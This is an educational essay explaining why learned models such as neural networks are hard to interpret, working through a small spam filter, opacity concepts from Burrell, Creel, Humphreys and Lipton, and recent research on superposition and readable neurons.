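# Why learned models are hard to read, and what students can understand about them

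## Hand-written programs and learned models

A computer program is a set of instructions that a machine carries out. For most of the history of computing, people wrote those instructions, and someone else with enough training and patience could read them and work out why the program behaved as it did. In machine learning, a developer instead supplies examples, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts a set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples reasonably well. The resulting program is called a learned model, and its behaviour depends on those numbers rather than on rules that a person wrote. Modern spam filters, photo search and chatbots all rely on learned models.

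Anyone with a copy of a learned model can print out its numbers, but reading them seldom explains how the model works. Researchers have spent years trying to work out what the numbers in large models do, with partial success. This is also a problem for teachers, who often explain a program by having students follow it line by line. Working through a small model by hand helps to show what causes the difficulty and to rule out other explanations.

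### A filter that a person wrote

Source code is the text of a program as a programmer writes it, in a language such as Python or C++. Other software translates it into the processor's elementary operations. Source code has a strict grammar, but programmers choose names and layout with human readers in mind.

Suppose a programmer wants to sort incoming messages into junk and genuine. Junk messages tend to mention prizes and free things, while messages about meetings nearly always come from colleagues. In Python the programmer might write:

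```python
def is_junk(message):
    words = message.lower().split()
    if "meeting" in words:
        return False
    return words.count("free") + words.count("prize") >= 2
```

The second line converts the message to lower case and splits it into words. If one of the words is "meeting", the program outputs "not junk" and stops. Otherwise it counts how often "free" and "prize" occur, and outputs "junk" if the total is two or more.

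The program splits the message "Free pizza at the meeting and a free prize draw" into ten words. Because one of them is "meeting", the program stops at the fourth line and answers "not junk". Without that word, it would have gone on to the last line, found a total of three, and answered "junk". A reader can point to the line that decided the answer and predict what changing it would do.

Rules like this one fail easily. A junk sender can get past it by putting "meeting" into every message. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write that hand-written rules are hard to get right because situations and data change over time and because features of a text interact, as when "don't" comes before "love". The more common method, they write, is to learn from examples that people have labelled with the right answer.

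### The same filter as a learned score

The learned version uses the same three words but not the rule. Its inputs are the number of times "free", "prize" and "meeting" occur, which are 2, 1 and 1 for the pizza message. Each count has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the count affects the result and in which direction. The sum also includes another number, the bias, whatever the message contains. The three weights and the bias are the model's four parameters.

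The method is logistic regression, and the calculation has two steps. The program multiplies each count by its weight, adds the products and adds the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

The score z can be any number, positive or negative. An S-shaped function, the sigmoid, then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1, so that it can serve as a probability that the message is junk:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

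If p is above 0.5, the filter answers "junk".

Suppose training has so far produced weights of 0.8 for "free", 1.5 for "prize" and −2.0 for "meeting", with a bias of −0.5. (These values are invented.) For the pizza message, the score is 0.8 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 − 2.0 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the sigmoid of 0.6 is about 0.65. The filter labels the message "junk", which is wrong because a colleague sent it.

### One training step

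For training, someone has already labelled the message with the correct answer, y = 1 for junk or y = 0 for genuine. The training procedure usually measures how bad the output was by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, which Jurafsky and Martin call the cross-entropy loss. Here the model gave the correct label, "genuine", a probability of about 0.35, so the loss is 1.04. A probability of 1 would have given a loss of zero.

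The procedure then works out, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent. For logistic regression the calculus comes out very simply:

new weight = old weight − η × (p − y) × x

The symbol η stands for the learning rate, a small number that the developer picks in advance. With η = 0.1 and an error p − y of 0.65, each parameter moves by about 0.065 times its input. The bias behaves like a weight whose input is always 1.

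| Parameter | Input | Before | Change | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight for "free" | 2 | 0.8 | −0.129 | 0.671 |
| Weight for "prize" | 1 | 1.5 | −0.065 | 1.435 |
| Weight for "meeting" | 1 | −2.0 | −0.065 | −2.065 |
| Bias | 1 | −0.5 | −0.065 | −0.565 |

With the new parameters the pizza message scores about 0.15, which gives a probability of 0.54. The filter still labels the message junk, though by a smaller margin, and the loss has fallen to 0.77. A second step on the same message would lower the probability to 0.44, and the label would change to "not junk". In practice the procedure moves on to other messages, and some of them move the same weights back in the opposite direction. A word that does not occur in a message has an input of zero, so its weight does not change.

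The negative weight for "meeting" built up from many small corrections of this kind, and no one ever wrote down that the word is a sign of a genuine message.

When training ends, the developer saves the parameters. From then on the program only counts, multiplies, adds and compares. It gives the same message the same score every time, and its mistakes no longer change the parameters unless someone trains it again. Engineers usually call this phase inference. Very large models work the same way, so a conversation with a chatbot ordinarily doesn't change its parameters.

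### A learned model that a person can read

This filter is a learned model, but a person can still read it because each weight belongs to a named input. With the weights from before the training step, one "meeting" cancels two and a half occurrences of "free", and one "prize" counts for nearly twice as much as one "free". A message with none of the three words scores −0.5, which corresponds to a junk probability of 0.38, so it passes. A reader can also trace the filter's mistake to the two occurrences of "free" and one of "prize", which together outweighed the single "meeting". Lecture slides from Stanford University explain a review classifier in the same way, with weights of +10 for "awesome", −10 for "abysmal" and −2 for "mediocre".

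So learning does not by itself make a model opaque, if opacity means that a given person cannot follow or explain how a system works (a condition with several distinct causes). But the programmer who required two suspicious words could give a reason for choosing two, while the weight of 0.8 can be explained only by the training messages and the order in which the procedure met them.

Interpretability here means how well a person can understand what a model computes by studying the model itself, and interpretability research is work to improve that understanding. Explainability means how well someone can account for a model's outputs to its users, often through a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output.

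### Neurons and layers

The message filter amounts to a single neuron. A neuron in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, applies a simple function to the sum and outputs one number, its activation. UNC Charlotte's *logistic regression* slides list several alternatives to the sigmoid for this function, including a step that outputs only 0 or 1, and the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

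A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side. The activations of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the output. Jurafsky and Martin describe a network as stacked logistic regression classifiers, which is an accurate description of the arithmetic. No step in a large network is harder to calculate than the sum above.

Stacking layers changes what a reader can learn from the weights. In the filter, a person decided what to count, so each input had a meaning before training began. A neuron in the third layer of a network receives the activations of the second layer, and training determined what those activations respond to, without anyone naming them. The parameters also depend more on chance. The loss of a logistic regression has a single lowest level, which training can approach from any starting point. A network's loss can have many low points, and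 training starts from small random numbers, so two runs on the same examples can end with quite different parameters.

### From four parameters to trillions

Ellis (2026), who teaches robotics at a high school in British Columbia, presents an image classifier that trains and runs on a circuit board costing 15 to 40 dollars in *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller*. The classifier sorts camera images into three classes: a blank page, a child's cup and a pen. Each input image has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers in all. The first layer slides four small grids of weights across the image, so each grid responds to the same local pattern wherever it appears. This layer has 112 parameters. The second layer does the same with eight grids and has 296. The final layer connects 6,728 activations to the three classes and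 has 20,187 parameters, bringing the total to 20,595.

The program around those parameters is about 1,750 lines of C++, and Ellis wrote it so that students could read every line, including the training code. A training run takes about nine minutes. The board then saves the weights to a memory card and can classify about six images a second. A student who has read all the code knows how the board calculates and corrects itself, but not what separates a cup from a pen, because that information is in the weights. Without saved weights, the same code starts from random numbers.

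Many classroom tools are built on much larger networks. AI4K12's resource entry *Teachable Machine* describes the Google tool of that name as one of the most popular online demonstrations of machine learning. Students show it a few images through a webcam and have a working classifier within minutes, because most of the training happened earlier. *A deep learning-based algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis detection in chest radiography*, a medical study that used the tool, explains that it starts from MobileNet, a network Google had already trained on 14 million images, and changes only the last two layers to fit the user's classes.

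MobileNet networks come in several sizes, and the one in Teachable Machine may be smaller than the versions with published parameter counts. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) uses MobileNetV2 to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones and reports 2,422,081 parameters. The project trained only 164,097 of them, about 7%, and the rest were already trained. *TinyCNN* (2026) uses the same network with an output layer for 38 classes of plant disease and healthy leaves, for a total of 2,272,550 parameters.

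Large language models, the models behind chatbots, are far bigger. Such a model takes in text and computes the probability that each word, or piece of a word, in its vocabulary comes next. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (Heaven, *LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But what's a parameter?*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, according to *JFinBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge. It is an open-weight model, which means the company has put its parameters online for others to download and run (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

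Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training an earlier model, Kimi K3, further, which changed the values of its parameters but not their number. *JFinBench* found the newer model 3.5 points better. Not every parameter takes part in every calculation. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 divides much of its network into 896 blocks, called experts, and uses 16 at a time, so about 104 billion parameters are active at once. The University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* material estimates that in a more ordinary mid-sized language model, about half of the parameters are in layers of neurons like those above, and another 38% or so are in attention layers, which carry information between different positions in the text.

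At one number a second, a person could read the parameters of Ellis's classifier in under six hours. The leaf classifier would take four weeks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly 89,000 years. Outsiders do not even know how many parameters many commercial models have. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares a new open model with four other open-weight models and three closed ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and shows only a dash for each closed model's total parameters.

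## What it means to call a model opaque

People call a model a black box for two reasons. One is secrecy: outsiders cannot read the parameters of a closed commercial model because the company does not publish them. Publishing them would fix that, but a model with public parameters can still be opaque. Anyone can download the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and still nobody can tell from them why it gave a particular answer.

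*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an engineer's definition of a black box as anything that one can view in terms of its inputs and outputs "without any knowledge of its internal workings". Both a transistor and the human mind can be black boxes. The definition leaves out why the knowledge is missing, and the remedy depends on the reason. In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) therefore suggest that the best strategy for making a system transparent varies from case to case.

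### Secrecy, lack of skill and mismatch

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three causes of opacity. One is secrecy. A company or government may keep a system private to protect its business or stop people from getting around it. The owner of the message filter described earlier would have a good reason to hide its weights, since junk senders could exploit the weight of −2.0 for "meeting".

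Another cause is lack of skill. The Python filter is perfectly open, but it is opaque to someone who has never learned to program.

Burrell's remaining cause is a mismatch between how a learned model computes and how people reason. Training adjusts very many numbers at once to lower the loss, and nothing in the procedure favours combinations that correspond to an idea a person already has. But someone who asks for an explanation usually wants a few reasons in words. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, adopts this diagnosis for machine learning. Creel writes that the system contains all the information needed to produce the output, but not always in the form of reasons that a human, however skilled, could understand as an explanation.

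A model can be opaque for more than one of these reasons at once. A closed chatbot is opaque to most of its users for all three, and removing one may change very little for them.

### Opaque to whom, and when

The lack of skill that Burrell describes is a fact about a person. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines opacity itself relative to a person. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge of it. It is *essentially* opaque to that person if they could not know all of them, given the kind of being they are.

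On the weaker definition, a program that is opaque to a student in September can stop being opaque to them by June. People can also disagree about which elements matter under this definition. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs as part of the justification and another finds too trivial to mention.

Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, considers most processes in computational science essentially opaque because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. Creel disputes the part about speed. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast for a person to follow, but anyone can examine the code and the log afterwards. The main obstacle is the number of steps, which a reader would need more than a lifetime to check even if the machine ran slowly.

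Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" may refer to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people who face it. Authors do not always make clear which they mean. Teachers often need the second meaning. In *Machine Learning for Non-Major Data Science Students*, Mike and Hazzan (2022) define "black box" and "white box" as two kinds of understanding that a learner can have. A learner with black-box understanding knows how outputs relate to inputs but not how the algorithm gets from one to the other. Mike and Hazzan add that training a model and using it are separate phases, and a learner may understand either one without the other. For example, a student who can compute the filter's score of 0.6 but has never seen gradient descent understands how the model is used but not how it is trained.

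"The model is opaque" is fair shorthand when no living person can explain the model's output and no existing course would enable anyone to. Opacity in this sense is not a matter of opinion.

### Algorithm, code and run

Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill, and asks what can still prevent skilled people who have access to a system from understanding it. The answer has three parts because there are three things to know about a running program.

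- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code brings that algorithm about.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

A person can have one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Under the Python filter's rule, a message that contains "meeting" is genuine, and otherwise two suspicious words make it junk. A reader who knows only this rule will predict that the message "Free lunch and a free talk after the meeting." is not junk. The program labels it junk because Python's `split` cuts the text at spaces and leaves the full stop attached, so the last word is "meeting." and does not match. The reader has functional transparency, or something close to it, but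 lacks structural transparency.

The same thing happens to professionals. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed one function with two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors, previously unknown to cosmologists, in software that was widely used in the field.

Knowing what happened during a particular run matters when an error comes from neither the rule nor the code. For example, cosmic rays can flip individual bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons, and reading the program would not reveal that a bit had flipped.

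Creel's scheme also describes precisely what people lack when they look at a neural network. With the weights and an input image, an engineer can trace the response of every neuron in a smaller network and arrive at its classification. But the trace does not show why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. A machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that results from it, and the engineer knows only the first. Students who have read all the code of Ellis's cup-and-pen classifier are in the same position.

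### The whole model, its parts and its training

Lipton wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) for machine learning researchers, who in Lipton's view were calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. The paper divides transparency into three notions.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton argues that human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. A model is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. Linear models have it because their training provably leads to a single solution, but deep (many-layered) networks do not.

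Suppose someone relabels the three inputs of the message filter as A, B and C. A person can still work out the score in a minute, so the filter remains simulatable. It is no longer decomposable, because a reader can't tell what "A has a weight of 0.8" means. A weight can mislead even when its input is named. Lipton points out that a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

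Later authors have used these terms rather freely. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) ranks the three notions so that every simulatable model is also decomposable, but the relabelled filter is a counterexample. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) apply "algorithmic transparency" to the procedure by which a finished model produces its output. This affects whether large models count as transparent. Lipton's definition rules out deep networks, but one that requires only an open mathematical path from input to output arguably includes any network whose owner has published it.

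Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, applied Lipton's scheme to a system that warns schools about students at risk of failing. They later added two footnotes saying they had confused "interpretability" with "explainability". The terms are easy to confuse, which is a reason to ask what an author means before accepting that a model is or isn't transparent.

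### Four hard cases

Definitions like these agree on small filters and secret neural networks, but differ on large open systems and on simple but tedious ones.

| System | Can outsiders get it? | Can a person work out one output by hand? | Can a person grasp the whole at once? | Does each part have a plain meaning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight language model | The parameters, yes | No | No | No |
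| Open-source operating system, ten million lines | Yes | Rarely | No | Mostly |
| Decision tree with 4,096 end points | If published | Yes, in 12 questions | No | If its questions do |
| k-nearest neighbours with 150 examples | If published | Yes, with patience | Hardly | If its measurements do |

Moonshot AI published the parameters of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they are no longer secret, although the parameter file does not include the texts used in training. Lack of skill is not the obstacle either, since many engineers know exactly which operations such a model performs. But nobody could carry out those operations by hand. Even counting only the 104 billion active parameters, a person who did one multiplication for each, at one per second, would need about 3,300 years to compute a single piece of a word. The individual parameters also lack plain meanings because of how networks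 store what they learn. The remaining source of opacity is the mismatch Burrell describes between the mathematics of learned models and the way people reason.

An operating system is the software that runs a computer's basic functions, and a large one contains millions of lines of code that people wrote. Reading ten million lines at one a second would take about four months without sleep, and understanding them would take longer. By Humphreys's definition, the system is opaque to each of its engineers.

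An operating system's parts are much easier to understand than a language model's, though. Programmers divided the system into pieces with names and purposes, and people can often find out why a piece exists by asking someone or reading the documentation. This advantage shrinks as the system ages. Creel describes a similar problem in climate models, which scientists assemble from separate models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation. To make the pieces work together, they add "kludges", local fixes with no theoretical justification. After enough of these, even competent programmers may not know which algorithm the whole program carries out. An old operating system full of patches could have the same problem.

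So dividing programs into readable hand-written ones and unreadable learned ones is too simple. The difference between the two message filters still applies, however, because someone once had a reason for each line of the operating system, even if the reason was only that the system crashed without it.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as "Is the patient's blood pressure over 150?" Each answer leads either to another question or to an end point, which gives a label. If every question has two answers and every branch is 12 questions long, the tree has 4,095 questions and 4,096 end points. A person can trace any single output in 12 steps but can't keep the whole tree in mind.

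Lipton noticed this gap and suggested splitting simulatability into two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to produce one output. Creel objects to judging a whole model by a single path, because a program might then count as transparent merely because someone could trace the one path that leads straight to an error message. Which version matters depends on who is asking. A patient who wants to know why the tree put her in the high-risk group needs only the 12 questions on her path, while an inspector who wants to know whether the tree treats men and women alike needs to see all 4,095.

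*Explaining machine learning with decision trees* describes a classroom project that uses this sort of tree. Students play noughts and crosses in Scratch, a programming language for children, and use their moves to train a tree that picks the next one. The tree "can get very big". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable. Lipton argues that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network, so using a decision tree doesn't guarantee transparency.

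**k-nearest neighbours.** This method has no weights to adjust. The program stores labelled examples, and when a new case arrives it measures the distance to each of them, picks the k closest and gives the label that most of those share. Mike and Hazzan teach it with a pen-and-paper worksheet about iris flowers. Each flower has four measurements, the length and width of its sepals and of its petals, and the distance between a new flower u and a stored flower x is

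d = √((u₁ − x₁)² + (u₂ − x₂)² + (u₃ − x₃)² + (u₄ − x₄)²)

The new flower measures 5, 3, 2 and 2. One stored flower, of the species setosa, measures 4.9, 3.0, 1.4 and 0.2. The squared differences are 0.01, 0, 0.36 and 3.24, which gives a distance of 1.9. The other two setosa flowers on the worksheet are about 1.96 away, and three versicolor flowers are between 2.9 and 3.5 away. With k = 1 or k = 3, the answer is setosa.

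K-nearest neighbours is a very simple procedure, but education researchers disagree about whether it is opaque. Horanai et al., in *An Education Tool That Supports Junior Learners*, chose it for a set of learning games because they thought it easy to understand. Whyte, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping data literacy trajectories in K-12 education*, reviewed 84 studies and sorted school activities partly by whether their models were transparent or opaque. Their framework gives k-nearest neighbours as an example of a transparent model, but elsewhere they list it among "less transparent classifiers". They also report that Kajiwara and colleagues (2023) called decision trees "white-box machine learning" and classed k-nearest neighbours, like neural networks, as a black box.

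Much of the disagreement goes away once the size of the problem is specified. The worksheet has six flowers and takes 24 squarings. The full set of 150 flowers takes 600, which Mike and Hazzan think might be too tedious for any learner. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the method's transparency depends on the number of neighbours, the measurements and the way of calculating distance.

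Some of it may also come from different ideas of what an explanation should contain. A decision tree supplies a rule that a student can read out. k-nearest neighbours can supply the flowers that determined the classification, but no statement of what separates setosa from versicolor. A student can also follow every step and miss what drives the result. If someone recorded petal width in millimetres and left the other three measurements in centimetres, petal width would dominate the distances, and the three nearest flowers would all be versicolor.

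Under Mike and Hazzan's definition, the method has no single right classification. It is a black box to a student who calls it from a software library and a white box to one who has worked out the six distances.

### Why publication and teaching are not enough

These distinctions support an argument about what schools can hope to achieve:

1. A person who cannot explain a model's output lacks access to the model, or lacks the training to read it, or has both and faces a computation that does not break down into reasons a person can follow.
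2. Publishing the model provides the access.
3. Teaching provides the training.
4. For large neural networks, people with full access and excellent training still cannot explain most outputs.
5. Therefore publication and teaching will not, by themselves, enable students to explain the outputs of such models.

If this is right, when a teacher cannot say why an image classifier mistook a cup for a pen, nobody else can either, whereas a teacher who has forgotten how a loop works can ask someone who knows.

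The list of causes in the first premise is probably incomplete, since it leaves out cosmic rays, for example. This matters little, because further causes would only give students more to deal with.

The premise about publication holds only for what the owner publishes. Creel discusses scores that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Some rely on the number of earlier arrests, and where the police arrest people of one race more often for the same conduct, those scores are skewed in the same way. A reader who did not know how the data came about would not learn this from the algorithm or the code.

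Teaching has limits. After a Python course, a student can read short programs but will find a program of ten million lines about as daunting as before. The student does at least know how to begin reading it, and can learn one part well.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is a claim about what is currently known. Humphreys's "at a time t" is useful here because the premise could become false. Researchers have already explained some of what happens inside large networks and may explain much more. The argument neither requires nor proves the stronger claim that such networks are essentially opaque to human beings. It also doesn't show that small models are opaque. A teacher who wants students to explain an output completely can choose a model for which the fourth premise is false, such as the message filter or the six irises.

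### "But everything is there to inspect"

Some people reject the fourth premise because an open model has no hidden parts. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can look up any parameter, record the activation of every neuron and repeat the calculation, which nobody can do with a human brain. They argue that calling such a model opaque confuses "complicated" with "hidden" and gives companies an excuse for not answering questions about their products.

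As Creel accepts, one can always trace the path a program takes, in a bare sense, but a complete record of a process need not explain it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a glass of water. A powerful enough computer could follow every molecule in the glass, leaving its owner with "a mountain of computer tape". The tape would have no entries for temperature or turbulence. To find them, a person would already need the concepts and a way to connect them with the positions of molecules.

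Even a small model can have this problem. The relabelled message filter has only four parameters, and "0.8 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 − 2.0 × 1 − 0.5" is its full calculation for the pizza message. But the calculation explains the verdict only to someone who knows that A, B and C stand for "free", "prize" and "meeting". In a large network, the inputs to most neurons also lack meaningful labels. Creel makes a similar point about long computations in general, which is that a person who could check every step might still not understand how the steps combine or how much each contributed to the result.

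Experts' inability to explain a network is no excuse for withholding it from them, because they often need access to it to find an explanation. Creel describes how researchers at Google investigated what an image classifier had learned about dumbbells. They started with random noise and altered it repeatedly, each time keeping the version that the network rated closer to "dumbbell". The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with pieces of muscular arm attached. The researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the network's training images had someone holding it.

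## Why parameters cannot be read one at a time

The Google researchers discovered the arms on the dumbbells by generating pictures, without working out what any particular weight meant. The usual argument against trying to read the weights has three premises: a large model has too many parameters for a person to read, a single parameter means nothing apart from the others, and grouping parameters by neuron, the obvious larger unit, doesn't help because neurons mix unrelated concepts. Most interpretability researchers accepted the premise about neurons until recently, but in 2026 several groups challenged it.

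### The number of parameters

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 35 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reading them at one per second would still take about 1,100 years.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Eleven hundred people could share the work and finish in a year. A national telephone directory might hold fifty million numbers, but a person can look up any of them without reading the rest, and the name beside it shows whose it is. Size alone would not make a model unreadable if its parameters were labelled in the same way.

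### What a single parameter means

A staircase light often has a switch at the top and another at the bottom. In the simplest arrangement, the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or.

A single neuron that outputs "on" whenever its weighted sum is above zero cannot implement the rule. Its bias b must be zero or less for it to output "off" when both switches are down. Both w₁ + b and w₂ + b must be above zero for it to output "on" when either switch alone is up. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is above zero too. So the neuron also outputs "on" when both switches are up, which is wrong.

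Two neurons and an output are enough. With 1 for "up" and 0 for "down":

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network has nine parameters. Its two neurons and its output each have two incoming weights and a bias, and the output's bias is zero. All four weights into the neurons equal 1. Two of them feed a neuron that counts the switches that are up, and the other two feed a neuron that is active only when both are up. A reader therefore cannot tell from a weight's value which neuron it feeds.

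Other values would do the job equally well. Each row of the next table gives the same four outputs.

| Version | Into h₁ | Bias of h₁ | Into h₂ | Bias of h₂ | Out of h₁ | Out of h₂ | Output bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Neurons swapped | 1, 1 | −1 | 1, 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| h₁ rescaled | 10, 10 | 0 | 1, 1 | −1 | 0.1 | −2 | 0 |
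| Another method | 1, −1 | 0 | −1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the output, because the output is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. A layer of two neurons can be ordered in two ways and a layer of ten in 3,628,800, and every ordering of a given layer computes the same function.

The rescaled version multiplies the weights leading into h₁ by 10 and divides the weight leading out of it by 10. The bias is also multiplied by 10, but it stays the same because it is zero. Since ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z), the activation of h₁ becomes ten times larger and its effect on the output stays the same. Any positive number would work in place of 10. Someone who compared weights, as a reader can with the message filter, would think the path through h₁ had become ten times stronger or weaker, depending on which weight they looked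 at.

The network in the last row computes exclusive-or by a different method. One neuron is active when only the first switch is up, and the other when only the second is. The two networks agree when each switch is fully up or down, but if both inputs were 0.5, the original would output 1 and this one 0. Training could produce either network, depending on the random numbers it started from.

So a parameter means nothing alone, in this network or in larger ones. This is also partly true of hand-written programs. The "2" at the end of the Python filter means nothing outside its line, and a programmer could rename every variable without changing what the program does. People understand programs by reading whole lines, and in the staircase network they can read whole neurons in the same way. The description "one neuron counts the switches that are up, and the other is active only when both are"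 remains true after the swap and the rescaling, apart from a factor of ten. If the neurons in a large model had descriptions like that, a person could read the descriptions and ignore the parameters.

### Neurons with more than one job

Early studies of image classifiers found some neurons with simple descriptions and others that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call the latter polysemantic. The best-known one, in the classifier InceptionV1, responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

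Language models looked harder to interpret in two results from 2023, which Cammarata recalls in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret them, and the median score was 0. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

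The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Suppose a network has to pass two facts, x₁ and x₂, through a single number. Each is 1 if true and 0 if false. The network can pass on h = x₁ − x₂ and recover the facts as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only x₁ is true, h is 1 and the network correctly recovers 1 and 0. If only x₂ is true, h is −1 and it correctly recovers 0 and 1. If both are true, h is 0 and the network loses both. But if each fact is true one time in ten, independently of the other, this happens only one time in a hundred, so the network halves the space it needs and rarely makes a mistake.

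In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested whether training would produce such arrangements without being designed to. Their smallest network compressed five artificial features into two numbers and then reconstructed all five, and training penalized errors on some features more than errors on others. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs like x₁ and x₂. At 90%, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

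The pentagon depends on the ReLU. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with the value 1 leaks into the reconstruction of each neighbour as cos 72°, or about 0.31. It leaks into the other two features as cos 144°, or about −0.81. The ReLU turns the negative values into zero, and a bias of −0.31 cancels the leak into the neighbours. The bias also lowers the true feature to 0.69, which slightly larger weights can raise back to 1.

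The experiment showed that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are rare and the model has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. It could not show how often this happens in large models, because the researchers had invented the features and so knew what to look for. If superposition is common in large models, a neuron might respond to several unrelated concepts only because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped trying to interpret individual neurons and trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping concepts.

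### The case for readable neurons

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, took part in the early research on InceptionV1 and argues that he and the rest of the field misread the evidence. The original example of superposition was a circuit in which a car concept seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata later found that no later neuron uses the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it. The neuron for cats and cars also has a simpler explanation, which is that it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

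Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

Superposition also predicts that a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons in small versions were coarser instead. One neuron covered many kinds of car, where larger versions had several neurons for particular kinds. This is better evidence than the reinterpretation of old examples, because the result could have matched the prediction.

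The evidence is less complete for language models. A neuron in a recent language model usually computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, passes one through a smooth variant of the ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers describe these two cases, called poles, separately. In a preliminary audit of another Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

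Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron starts responding to related inputs during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might well call its inputs unrelated.

The essay calls its thesis a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the 90% figure, which depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. One neuron that detects references to the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it often predicts the next word will be "boat". The software had missed this because it examined only the text before the neuron fired. The example supports Cammarata's case, but it also suggests a risk, since a determined analyst can find a common theme in almost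 any mixture. A better test of a description is whether it predicts how the neuron will respond to new text.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and two colleagues (2026) ran tests of this sort on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like Kimi K3, the model uses only some of its experts at a time. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, for example, that increase would lower the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5% to about 12.8%.

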